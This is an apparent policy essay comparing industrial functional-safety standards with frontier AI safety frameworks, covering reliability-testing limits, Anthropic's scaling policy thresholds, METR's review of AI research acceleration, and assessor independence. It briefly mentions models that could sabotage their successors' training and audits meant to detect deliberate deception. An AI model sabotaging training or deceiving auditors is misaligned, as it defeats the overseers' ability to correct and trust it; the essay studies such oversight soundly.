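If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 1% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.01 gives t = ln 100 ÷ λ, or about 4.6 ÷ λ.

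| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | One copy | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 460,000 | 53 years | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 46 million | 5,300 years | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 53 years |

Braband and Schäbe's figure of 300 million hours for SIL 4 is lower because it is based on the lenient end of the band and 95% confidence.

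Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. If engineers tested one copy, they would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

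They also considered a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. But a flight system that handles ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than 3 in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the program's trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

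Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their assumptions, the observer should put the chance of another t hours without failure at t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen the program run for a billion hours without failure.

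Someone who already had strong reasons to trust the program would need less testing, but those reasons need evidence too. Suppose a development method has produced eight sufficiently reliable systems in eight attempts. The formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the ninth attempt an expected chance of success of (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 90%. The remaining 10% doubt is far too much to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

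Systems this reliable may still exist. American telephone exchanges reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this by operating many exchanges for years, while a safety engineer needs to know how reliable a system is before the first one goes into service.

### What has changed since 1993

Testing has become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that fast computers can now simulate very long periods of operation. This helps most with functions that rarely have to act. To show with 99% confidence that a shutdown program fails on fewer than one in 100,000 demands, testers need 460,000 simulated demands without a failure, which would take 53 days at ten seconds each. Testing can therefore reach the on-demand floor for some simple functions, but it mostly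 can't reach the hourly floor.

However, other doubts then matter more. The simulator may not behave like the real plant, or the software that checks the answers may miss a wrong one. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out the condition that matters, another million successful tests won't reduce that chance.

Littlewood and Strigini also object that people cite them for a fixed limit, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, which they never proposed. They think the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. If they rewrote the 1993 paper, they would emphasize confidence more, including confidence that a program has no faults. Careful design and mathematical proof provide evidence for that, but they don't directly show how often a faulty program would fail.

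This approach could in principle get below the floor. If engineers are 99.9% sure that a program is perfect, and an imperfect one would fail on one demand in 1,000, the chance of failure on any one demand is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But someone has to justify the 99.9%, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

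Reliability requirements have become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in ten million. For a newer reactor design proposed for Britain, the limit was one in a billion.

Daniels and Tudor reject the statistical approach more thoroughly. They argue that software failures aren't random enough for these formulas. A program whose run counter overflows after 65,535 works 65,535 times and then fails. A program that can't handle 29 February could have started on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. They also argue that running a million copies for an hour isn't as informative as running one copy for a million hours, because some faults appear only after a long time.

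If they are right, the 53 years in the last column of the table is too optimistic. Before a program enters service, they would rather have direct evidence that it is safe for its intended use. Their criticism is a reason to distrust figures near the floor, but it doesn't support lower ones. Littlewood and Strigini would let society openly accept a weaker requirement, as a political decision about risk, when the evidence can't support the strict one.

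### The unwritten levels above ASL-3

Anthropic left its upper levels undefined for a different reason. Its policy was meant for dangers that didn't exist yet, and safeguards designed in 2023 for models several generations ahead might have protected against the wrong things. Anthropic recalls that when it wrote the first version that year, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate a computer.

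Anthropic had promised to define each undefined level by a deadline, but it dropped that promise in March 2025, less than two months before it first activated ASL-3. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The blank levels still restricted Anthropic, because in version 2.2 it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or releasing any model that reached it. ASL-4, the expected requirement for a model that could substantially improve a state's weapons programme, had no safeguards yet. Unless Anthropic used its escape clause, it couldn't train such a model until those safeguards were written.

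Anthropic removed the upper levels in version 3.0 of its policy because it had come to regard lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument has to cover. Anthropic concedes a drawback: developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

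Anthropic doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It acknowledges that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. That seems right, since an ASL-4 written to fit whatever a company already does would be worse than none. GovAI points out that the old policy set requirements for two levels beyond current capabilities, while the new one covers only the next. But ASL-4 was never clearly defined, so Anthropic gave up less than it would seem from the number of levels.

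Security was the most concrete part of the upper levels, because Anthropic could use a scale from the research organisation RAND. RAND's security levels (SLs, distinct from SILs) describe which attackers a developer can keep away from its model weights. These attackers range from amateurs at SL1, through professional opportunists and criminal groups, to the most capable states, whose ordinary operations are covered by SL4 and top-priority operations by SL5. The old ASL-4 security standard corresponded to SL4, which Anthropic now only recommends to the industry.

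RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected it to require help from national security agencies. RAND kept this grade even though nobody can currently reach it, whereas IEC left out grades that nobody can demonstrate. For security, including the unreachable grade seems useful because developers can see from the scale that their model isn't protected if it would be worth a top-priority operation by a foreign state. Anthropic had started ambitious research projects on stronger security by April 2026, but it has no deadline for them to succeed.

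### Five wordings of one threshold

The threshold for automated AI research is the closest thing Anthropic's scale has to a top, because an AI that rapidly improves AI could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic has worded this threshold five different ways in less than two years.

| In force from | What would meet the threshold | What the wording was meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that significantly advances AI development | No threshold covered AI that speeds up AI research |
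| March 2025 | Two thresholds: replacing an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress | It was unclear which abilities needed more than ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Probably that the lower threshold had become hard to rule out |
| April 2026 | Twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities | Readers could take it to mean twice the productivity of researchers |
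| July 2026 | Twice the rate, in a way that makes further acceleration likely | AI might only be making up for a slowdown |

Under the 2025 wording, Anthropic could rule out both thresholds fairly simply, by showing that a model couldn't complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that failed this check was far from able to replace a researcher. As models improved, the check became less useful, and by February 2026 Anthropic was relying on judgements it considered too subjective. Two weeks after saying so, it replaced both thresholds with one based on the pace of progress.

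In its April change, Anthropic clarified that it meant improvement in the models rather than researchers' productivity. If AI tools let every researcher design twice as many experiments, but the computing power to run them stayed the same, productivity would in one sense double, while models might improve only slightly faster.

In July, Anthropic addressed the case where a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools bring it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the trend might just as well continue as accelerate. Its comparison now includes the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Models can also meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and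 engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Each of these changes resolves an ambiguity, but together they have moved the threshold away from anything a tester can measure in a single model. Testers can try to determine before release whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, though this is hard. A doubling in the rate of progress has to be measured across a whole company, which may not notice it until months later unless it relies on its expectations, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

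Even with the July wording, the result can depend on a very small difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

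### Bounded harm and unknown hazards

A closed scale works well when the harm has a limit. Carmakers rate severity no higher than S3, whether a crash kills one person or fifty, because even a terrible crash lasts only seconds and involves a limited number of people. In the SIL calculation, engineers can account for worse accidents by lowering the tolerable frequency, but only down to a floor.

A very large harm would require a probability of failure far below 10⁻⁵, the lowest that SIL 4 covers. Suppose the company tolerates 5 × 10⁻⁶ bursts a year because each might kill one person. In proportion, it could tolerate an accident that kills a million people only 5 × 10⁻¹² times a year, or once in 200 billion years. If the dangerous situation arose once a year, three independent SIL 4 functions could meet this target on paper, since 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ is 10⁻¹⁵. But if a single cause had even a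 one-in-a-million chance of disabling all three, the accident would happen at least 200,000 times too often. A fourth function with the same weakness would not help.

At that point, the only advice left from functional safety is to reduce the harm or remove the hazard. For a dangerous model, this would mean removing the dangerous capability or not building the model. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, so at least some of these dangers are this large.

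A company can extend an open scale to cover dangers that nobody foresaw. In February 2026, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could sabotage the training of their successors, a danger that would have been hard to describe precisely in 2023. Standards bodies would have taken years to do the same. But a company can remove a danger just as quickly. In the same revision, as GovAI notes, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list without explaining why.

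The greater weakness of an open scale is that it rules nothing out. An engineer who claims one failure in 10¹¹ hours for a single controller has broken a rule that an inspector can cite. AI developers have no similar rule for when a model has become too dangerous for any argument about safeguards to be believable. Leaving the top level blank seems defensible as long as a developer may not go past it until someone has defined it. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained that condition, and dropping it probably mattered more than dropping the names ASL-4 and ASL-5.

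### A level that means "do not build"

Another option is to end the AI scale with a level at which nobody may build or release the system. Other fields have similar categories, such as IEC's class I risks and the experiments on dangerous microbes that the US government won't fund. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. In October 2025, signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was strong public support for developing such AI and broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely.

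The argument for such a level is that if nobody can show the safeguards are good enough, building the system anyway means accepting a risk of unknown size on everyone else's behalf. A ban agreed in advance also means that a company doesn't have to make the decision when it has just spent heavily on a finished model and its competitors are about to release theirs. And if a model needed SL5 security, which RAND considered impossible, a ban on training it would at least prevent its theft.

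But a ban needs a definition, and the five wordings show how hard it is to write one. A court could not easily apply a rule about whether faster progress "seems likely" to lead to more acceleration. Developers also discover many abilities only after training, so a ban on building a dangerous model has to rely on a forecast. A ban on release could rely on tests, but the company would still have the model, so the ban would do little about automated research, where the danger comes mostly from use inside the company.

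A severe penalty also gives a developer a reason to conclude that its model falls just below the limit. Anthropic saw this problem in its own earlier policy. A ban would strengthen this incentive, because a measurement of 1.97 against a limit of 2 would be worth a great deal of money to the developer.

Amodei opposes a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he accepts that some systems shouldn't be built, but he leaves the company to decide when that point has come. His argument about rival states is weaker against an international ban than against one that binds only some developers. But an international ban would need a way to detect violations, and measuring computing power would miss some of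 the most capable models.

Amodei instead proposes legal speed limits, meant to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement. The limits would restrict the pace of development without banning any models. Regulators wouldn't have to decide which model was too dangerous, and people would have more time to study each generation before the next.

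They would still have to measure the pace. According to Zinner, Anthropic first warned investors in its stock-market filings that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and added a week later that this had already occurred. If the pace of progress doubled and a regulator waited for a year of data before acting, developers would by then have made two years of progress at the old pace.

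## Who judges whether a level is required and has been met?

The person who decides whether a shutdown function needs SIL 3, or whether a model has crossed a threshold, often works for the company that would bear the cost. A supplier saves money if its function needs only SIL 2, and a developer avoids new safeguards if its model falls just short of the threshold. Functional safety standards therefore require assessors to be more independent at higher levels. AI developers mostly decide for themselves, although in 2026 Anthropic let an outside evaluator examine one such decision in unusual detail.

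### How independence rises with the level

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which people who didn't do the work judge whether it has achieved the necessary safety. The assessors must have access to everyone involved and all relevant information. The standard distinguishes between an independent person (who has no direct responsibility for the work), an independent department, and an independent organisation (which has its own management and resources).

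The standard bases its choice among these on the possible consequences when assessors examine the hazard analysis, installation and operation, and on the SIL when they examine the design of the safety system. The two scales follow the same pattern.

| Consequence of an accident | SIL of the system | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | SIL 1 | Person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | SIL 2 | Person or department |
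| Several deaths | SIL 3 | Department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | SIL 4 | Organisation |

Where there is a choice, engineers should favour the more independent assessor if the design is complex or new, or if they have little experience with similar designs. The pressure vessel's shutdown required SIL 2, so an engineer from another team could assess it if the design was familiar. Without the relief valve, it required SIL 4, which only an independent organisation can assess. A frontier model that could contribute to very many deaths would also need an independent organisation to assess it, from the hazard analysis onwards.

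IEC accepts that a large firm may use a body of its own even as the independent organisation, provided that body's management and resources are separate from those of the developers.

ISO 26262 has four grades of independence.

| Grade | Who carries out the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only recommended, but anyone who does it must not have produced the work |
| I1 | Someone who didn't produce the work |
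| I2 | Someone outside the team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The final safety assessment needs no particular independence at ASIL A, I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. A carmaker could therefore have a teammate assess the brake lights but would need someone from a separate department to assess the steering.

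The review of the hazard analysis, however, needs I3 whatever the resulting ASIL. This seems right, because if the required independence depended on the ASIL, a team could escape scrutiny by giving its own product a low rating.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong at this step. Boeing rated unintended activation of the aircraft's new flight control software as "major" in normal flight, two categories below catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond correctly and quickly. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. The software later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

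There is little direct evidence of how much independent assessment improves functional safety. Manufacturers commonly choose and pay the companies that certify their products, which gives those companies a reason to please them. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the improvement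 can't all be credited to changing who paid the auditors.

### Anthropic's procedure for a Risk Report

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

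The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for proceeding depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the claim that the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. The extra check is sensible because almost any developer could use that argument to excuse almost any model.

Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the automated research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully judging its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. At least 200 employees also see the full version and could object if the public one leaves out too much.

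The first condition requires Anthropic to bring in a reviewer only after it has given its own model the highest rating, whereas a carmaker needs its most independent reviewer to check the rating itself. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, this condition doesn't require a reviewer who could correct the mistake.

Under powers that Anthropic introduced in 2026, the trustees can request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They receive a version redacted only for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company may already have acted on the report by then. It hopes to have these reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but it doesn't yet promise this.

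According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, the trustees are financially disinterested and also generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust checks the chief executive acting alone more strongly than it checks the founders as a group.

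About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The review does not cover whether Anthropic's conclusions were right.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make the decision internally, under the 2025 versions of their frameworks.

| Developer | Who examines the evidence | Who decides | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Compulsory for redacted reports on highly capable models, or if the trust asks |
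| OpenAI | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety teams | Internal governance councils | Not compulsory |

None of the three requires an outsider's approval before release. Anthropic has gone furthest in writing down when an outsider must at least comment.

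### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR first tested this arrangement on the February Risk Report and found that the case for a "very low" risk from automated research was inadequate. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* anticipated changes to Anthropic's text but reached the same conclusion.

In August, Anthropic rated this risk "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says Anthropic seemed noticeably less confident in the rating, because models were now scoring close to the maximum on its best tests. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the speedup at which its threshold applies.

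The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated the factor of 1.97 from one indicator in this version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions were accurate, but only the public one made the threshold seem comfortably distant.

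On 5 November, METR published its review of this part of the August report, in which it called the threshold that the July models might already have crossed an "early warning threshold". Such a threshold is meant to be reached before the danger arises, so METR could still agree that the catastrophic risk from these models was low.

### Measuring the acceleration

The review was part of a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave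 it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
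| Alternative choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The figure was lower when other developers' models were included, and METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The METR team was not unanimous about the overall judgement, which also drew on evidence METR could not publish.

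Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's recently published estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. Someone who follows only public releases will therefore tend to notice an acceleration late. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Anthropic's own staff disagreed among themselves about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

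In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this estimate could be consistent with only a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

The figures in Anthropic's policy can illustrate Cotra's reasoning. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. A year at twice that pace would bring an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. That progress depends on experiments as well as researchers. Under a simple model in which both matter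 equally and the computing power for experiments grows as before, making algorithmic progress three times as fast takes about 3 × 3 = 9 times as much research labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises her guess to about 10 because the easiest improvements are made first.

The match with 12 is suggestive, but Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Cotra concluded from the published findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

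### What METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of material it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material.

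Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. This concern is serious, since publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead could give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

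Confidential disclosure to a public authority would avoid most of this problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, and the company declined on commercial grounds. In his reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne requested a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's answer will show whether it objects to publication or to outside scrutiny more generally.

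METR's position differs from that of an assessor under IEC 61508. It is a separate organisation and takes no fee, so it is well protected against financial pressure. But its access depended on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, a worry that an assessor with a right to see everything wouldn't have.

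Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. During the Anthropic study, the company offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from such work.

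METR can't stop a release, so the criticism that it lacks authority is hard to answer. The criticism that it lacks independence has been less convincing since the autumn of 2026. METR publicly disputed the impression Anthropic had given in August and told readers how much the company had redacted, and an assessor captured by the company would probably have done neither.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October while METR's study was still under way, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and required that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic would find it harder to rely on the most agreeable evaluator if several examined the same decision, but there is only one outside opinion on each subject if each evaluator examines a different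 one.

### The November determination

Anthropic made its decision about the threshold during its stock-market listing. In the first amendment to its filing, on 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the second, on 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner, who compared both amendments with the original filing, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

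METR's findings came out five days before Anthropic's determination and may have influenced it. But Anthropic relied partly on its expectations for future models, and METR could not describe the forecasts behind those expectations. METR examined the past acceleration, while Anthropic alone made the final judgement about the future. The public has even less evidence for that judgement than for METR's estimate.

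Making the announcement in its share listing also gave Anthropic a reason for candour that its safety policy could not provide. US law makes a company liable for materially misleading statements in the documents it files when it sells shares. A wrong answer in a prospectus can therefore lead to lawsuits from investors, while one in a voluntary safety report can damage a company's reputation.

### The incentive not to declare

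Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, declaring that a model had crossed the highest research threshold could have forced a pause and made the company lose its place among the leading developers, while concluding that the model was just below it would have had almost no downside for the company.

This can affect the result even if a company doesn't lie. METR's alternative methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, with the threshold of 2 well inside that range, and METR thought most of the methods fitted the data about equally well. Staff who sincerely prefer a method that gives 1.8 will find respectable arguments for it. If their employer would lose billions by choosing 2.1, they have a reason to examine the arguments against their preferred method especially carefully. The supplier that wants SIL 2 faces the same pressure, which is one reason the standards call for an independent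 assessor.

Anthropic argues for version 3.0 on the grounds that a developer will judge its models more honestly if a high rating doesn't automatically stop its work. Crossing the threshold now leads to research, logging, testing and reports, which are much easier to accept than a pause. This argument fits what happened in November, when Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expectations, without waiting for a current model to cross it. Under the old policy, it would have had a strong reason to wait.

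One declaration is weak evidence, however, particularly when the share offering created its own pressure to disclose. Anthropic also still has some of its old incentive not to declare, because a declaration makes outside review compulsory for a significantly redacted report and could oblige the company to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic made honest declarations easier largely by reducing their consequences, so a declaration now protects people less than one would have under the old policy, if Anthropic had ever made one.

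Another way to reduce the incentive is to let someone else decide whether the threshold applies. Anthropic seems to agree in principle, arguing in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must provide safety arguments and which of those arguments are adequate.

### What the law requires of outside assessors

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to a general duty to use outside evaluators. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories promise to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model as well as evaluating it themselves. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for qualified evaluators early on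 and found none. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the duty most where the necessary skills are hardest to find.

California's SB 53, which applies from January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. For each new model, developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so. Before passing the law, legislators removed a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required such audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

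New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 with an agreement to bring it closer to the Californian law, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports and does not require independent audits. More recently, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Under a pledge of this kind, the company chooses the auditor and decides how much the auditor may see.

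These rules mostly require disclosure of any use of outsiders. None of them lets an assessor withhold approval and, unlike IEC 61508, none requires assessors' independence to increase in steps with the danger.

### Graded levels of AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes such steps. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit with restricted access, much like the outside tests that developers already commission. AAL-4 would use continuous checks that could detect deliberate deception, and it would be strong enough to support an international treaty. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

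These levels cover the assessor's access to information, which the older independence grades leave out. IEC 61508 can focus on who the assessor is because it already entitles every assessor to the relevant information. For AI, access is scarcer than independence. A completely independent auditor who sees only a public chatbot can say little about a company's internal research, while METR learned a great deal in eleven weeks from internal records and interviews.

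The proposal would also let a buyer or regulator ask for a particular depth of audit without negotiating each one, much as a plant operator can order a SIL 2 system. But an audit level measures confidence in a claim, not how safe the model is, so an AAL-4 audit could establish with little doubt that a model is dangerous.

Staffing may limit such a scheme more than definitions do. METR's study of one question at one company took the equivalent of two and a half people working for most of a season, and continuous audits of every frontier developer would need many more people with the same rare skills. Anthropic describes its outside reviews as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for them.

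## Should tiers be set by capability, by estimated risk, or by both?

AI developers mostly set thresholds by capability. Regulators of other dangerous industries often use risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. The US limit for airliners is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

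A numerical risk limit means little until someone states what it covers. The US used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the earlier total of 90. An AI developer that set separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage would have to add them up to know how much total risk it was accepting.

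### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

No test of an AI model measures risk directly, so developers need a risk model, which sets out the steps from a capability to a harm and the estimated likelihood of each step. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a regulator lets a new model add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage. Twenty criminal groups each attempt such an attack once a year, and all would use the model. If the model's help raises each group's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, the added risk is about 20 × 0.05 = 1 point, just within the limit. A more helpful model needs safeguards that keep most of the groups from getting its help.

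| Extra chance of success per attempt | Share of groups the safeguards must stop, if 20 try | If 40 try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | None | 50% |
| 0.5 points | 90% | 95% |
| 5 points | 99% | 99.5% |

If experts can say which test score corresponds to 0.5 points of extra success, that score can serve as a capability threshold, with 90% as the required safeguard level. But a pure capability threshold ignores the number of groups, as the last column shows. If that number doubles, the share of groups that the safeguards can let through must halve, even though the model is the same.

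### The case for letting capability decide

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Their main reason is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare by nature, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

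Errors also multiply along a chain of estimates. A biological attack can be divided into five steps: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If the estimate for each step could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, in either direction. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, but would still typically leave a factor of about 12. Few people would want a release to depend on a number that uncertain, especially one produced by the company that wants to release the model. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can exploit the uncertainty to get the low estimate it wants and make it look scientific.

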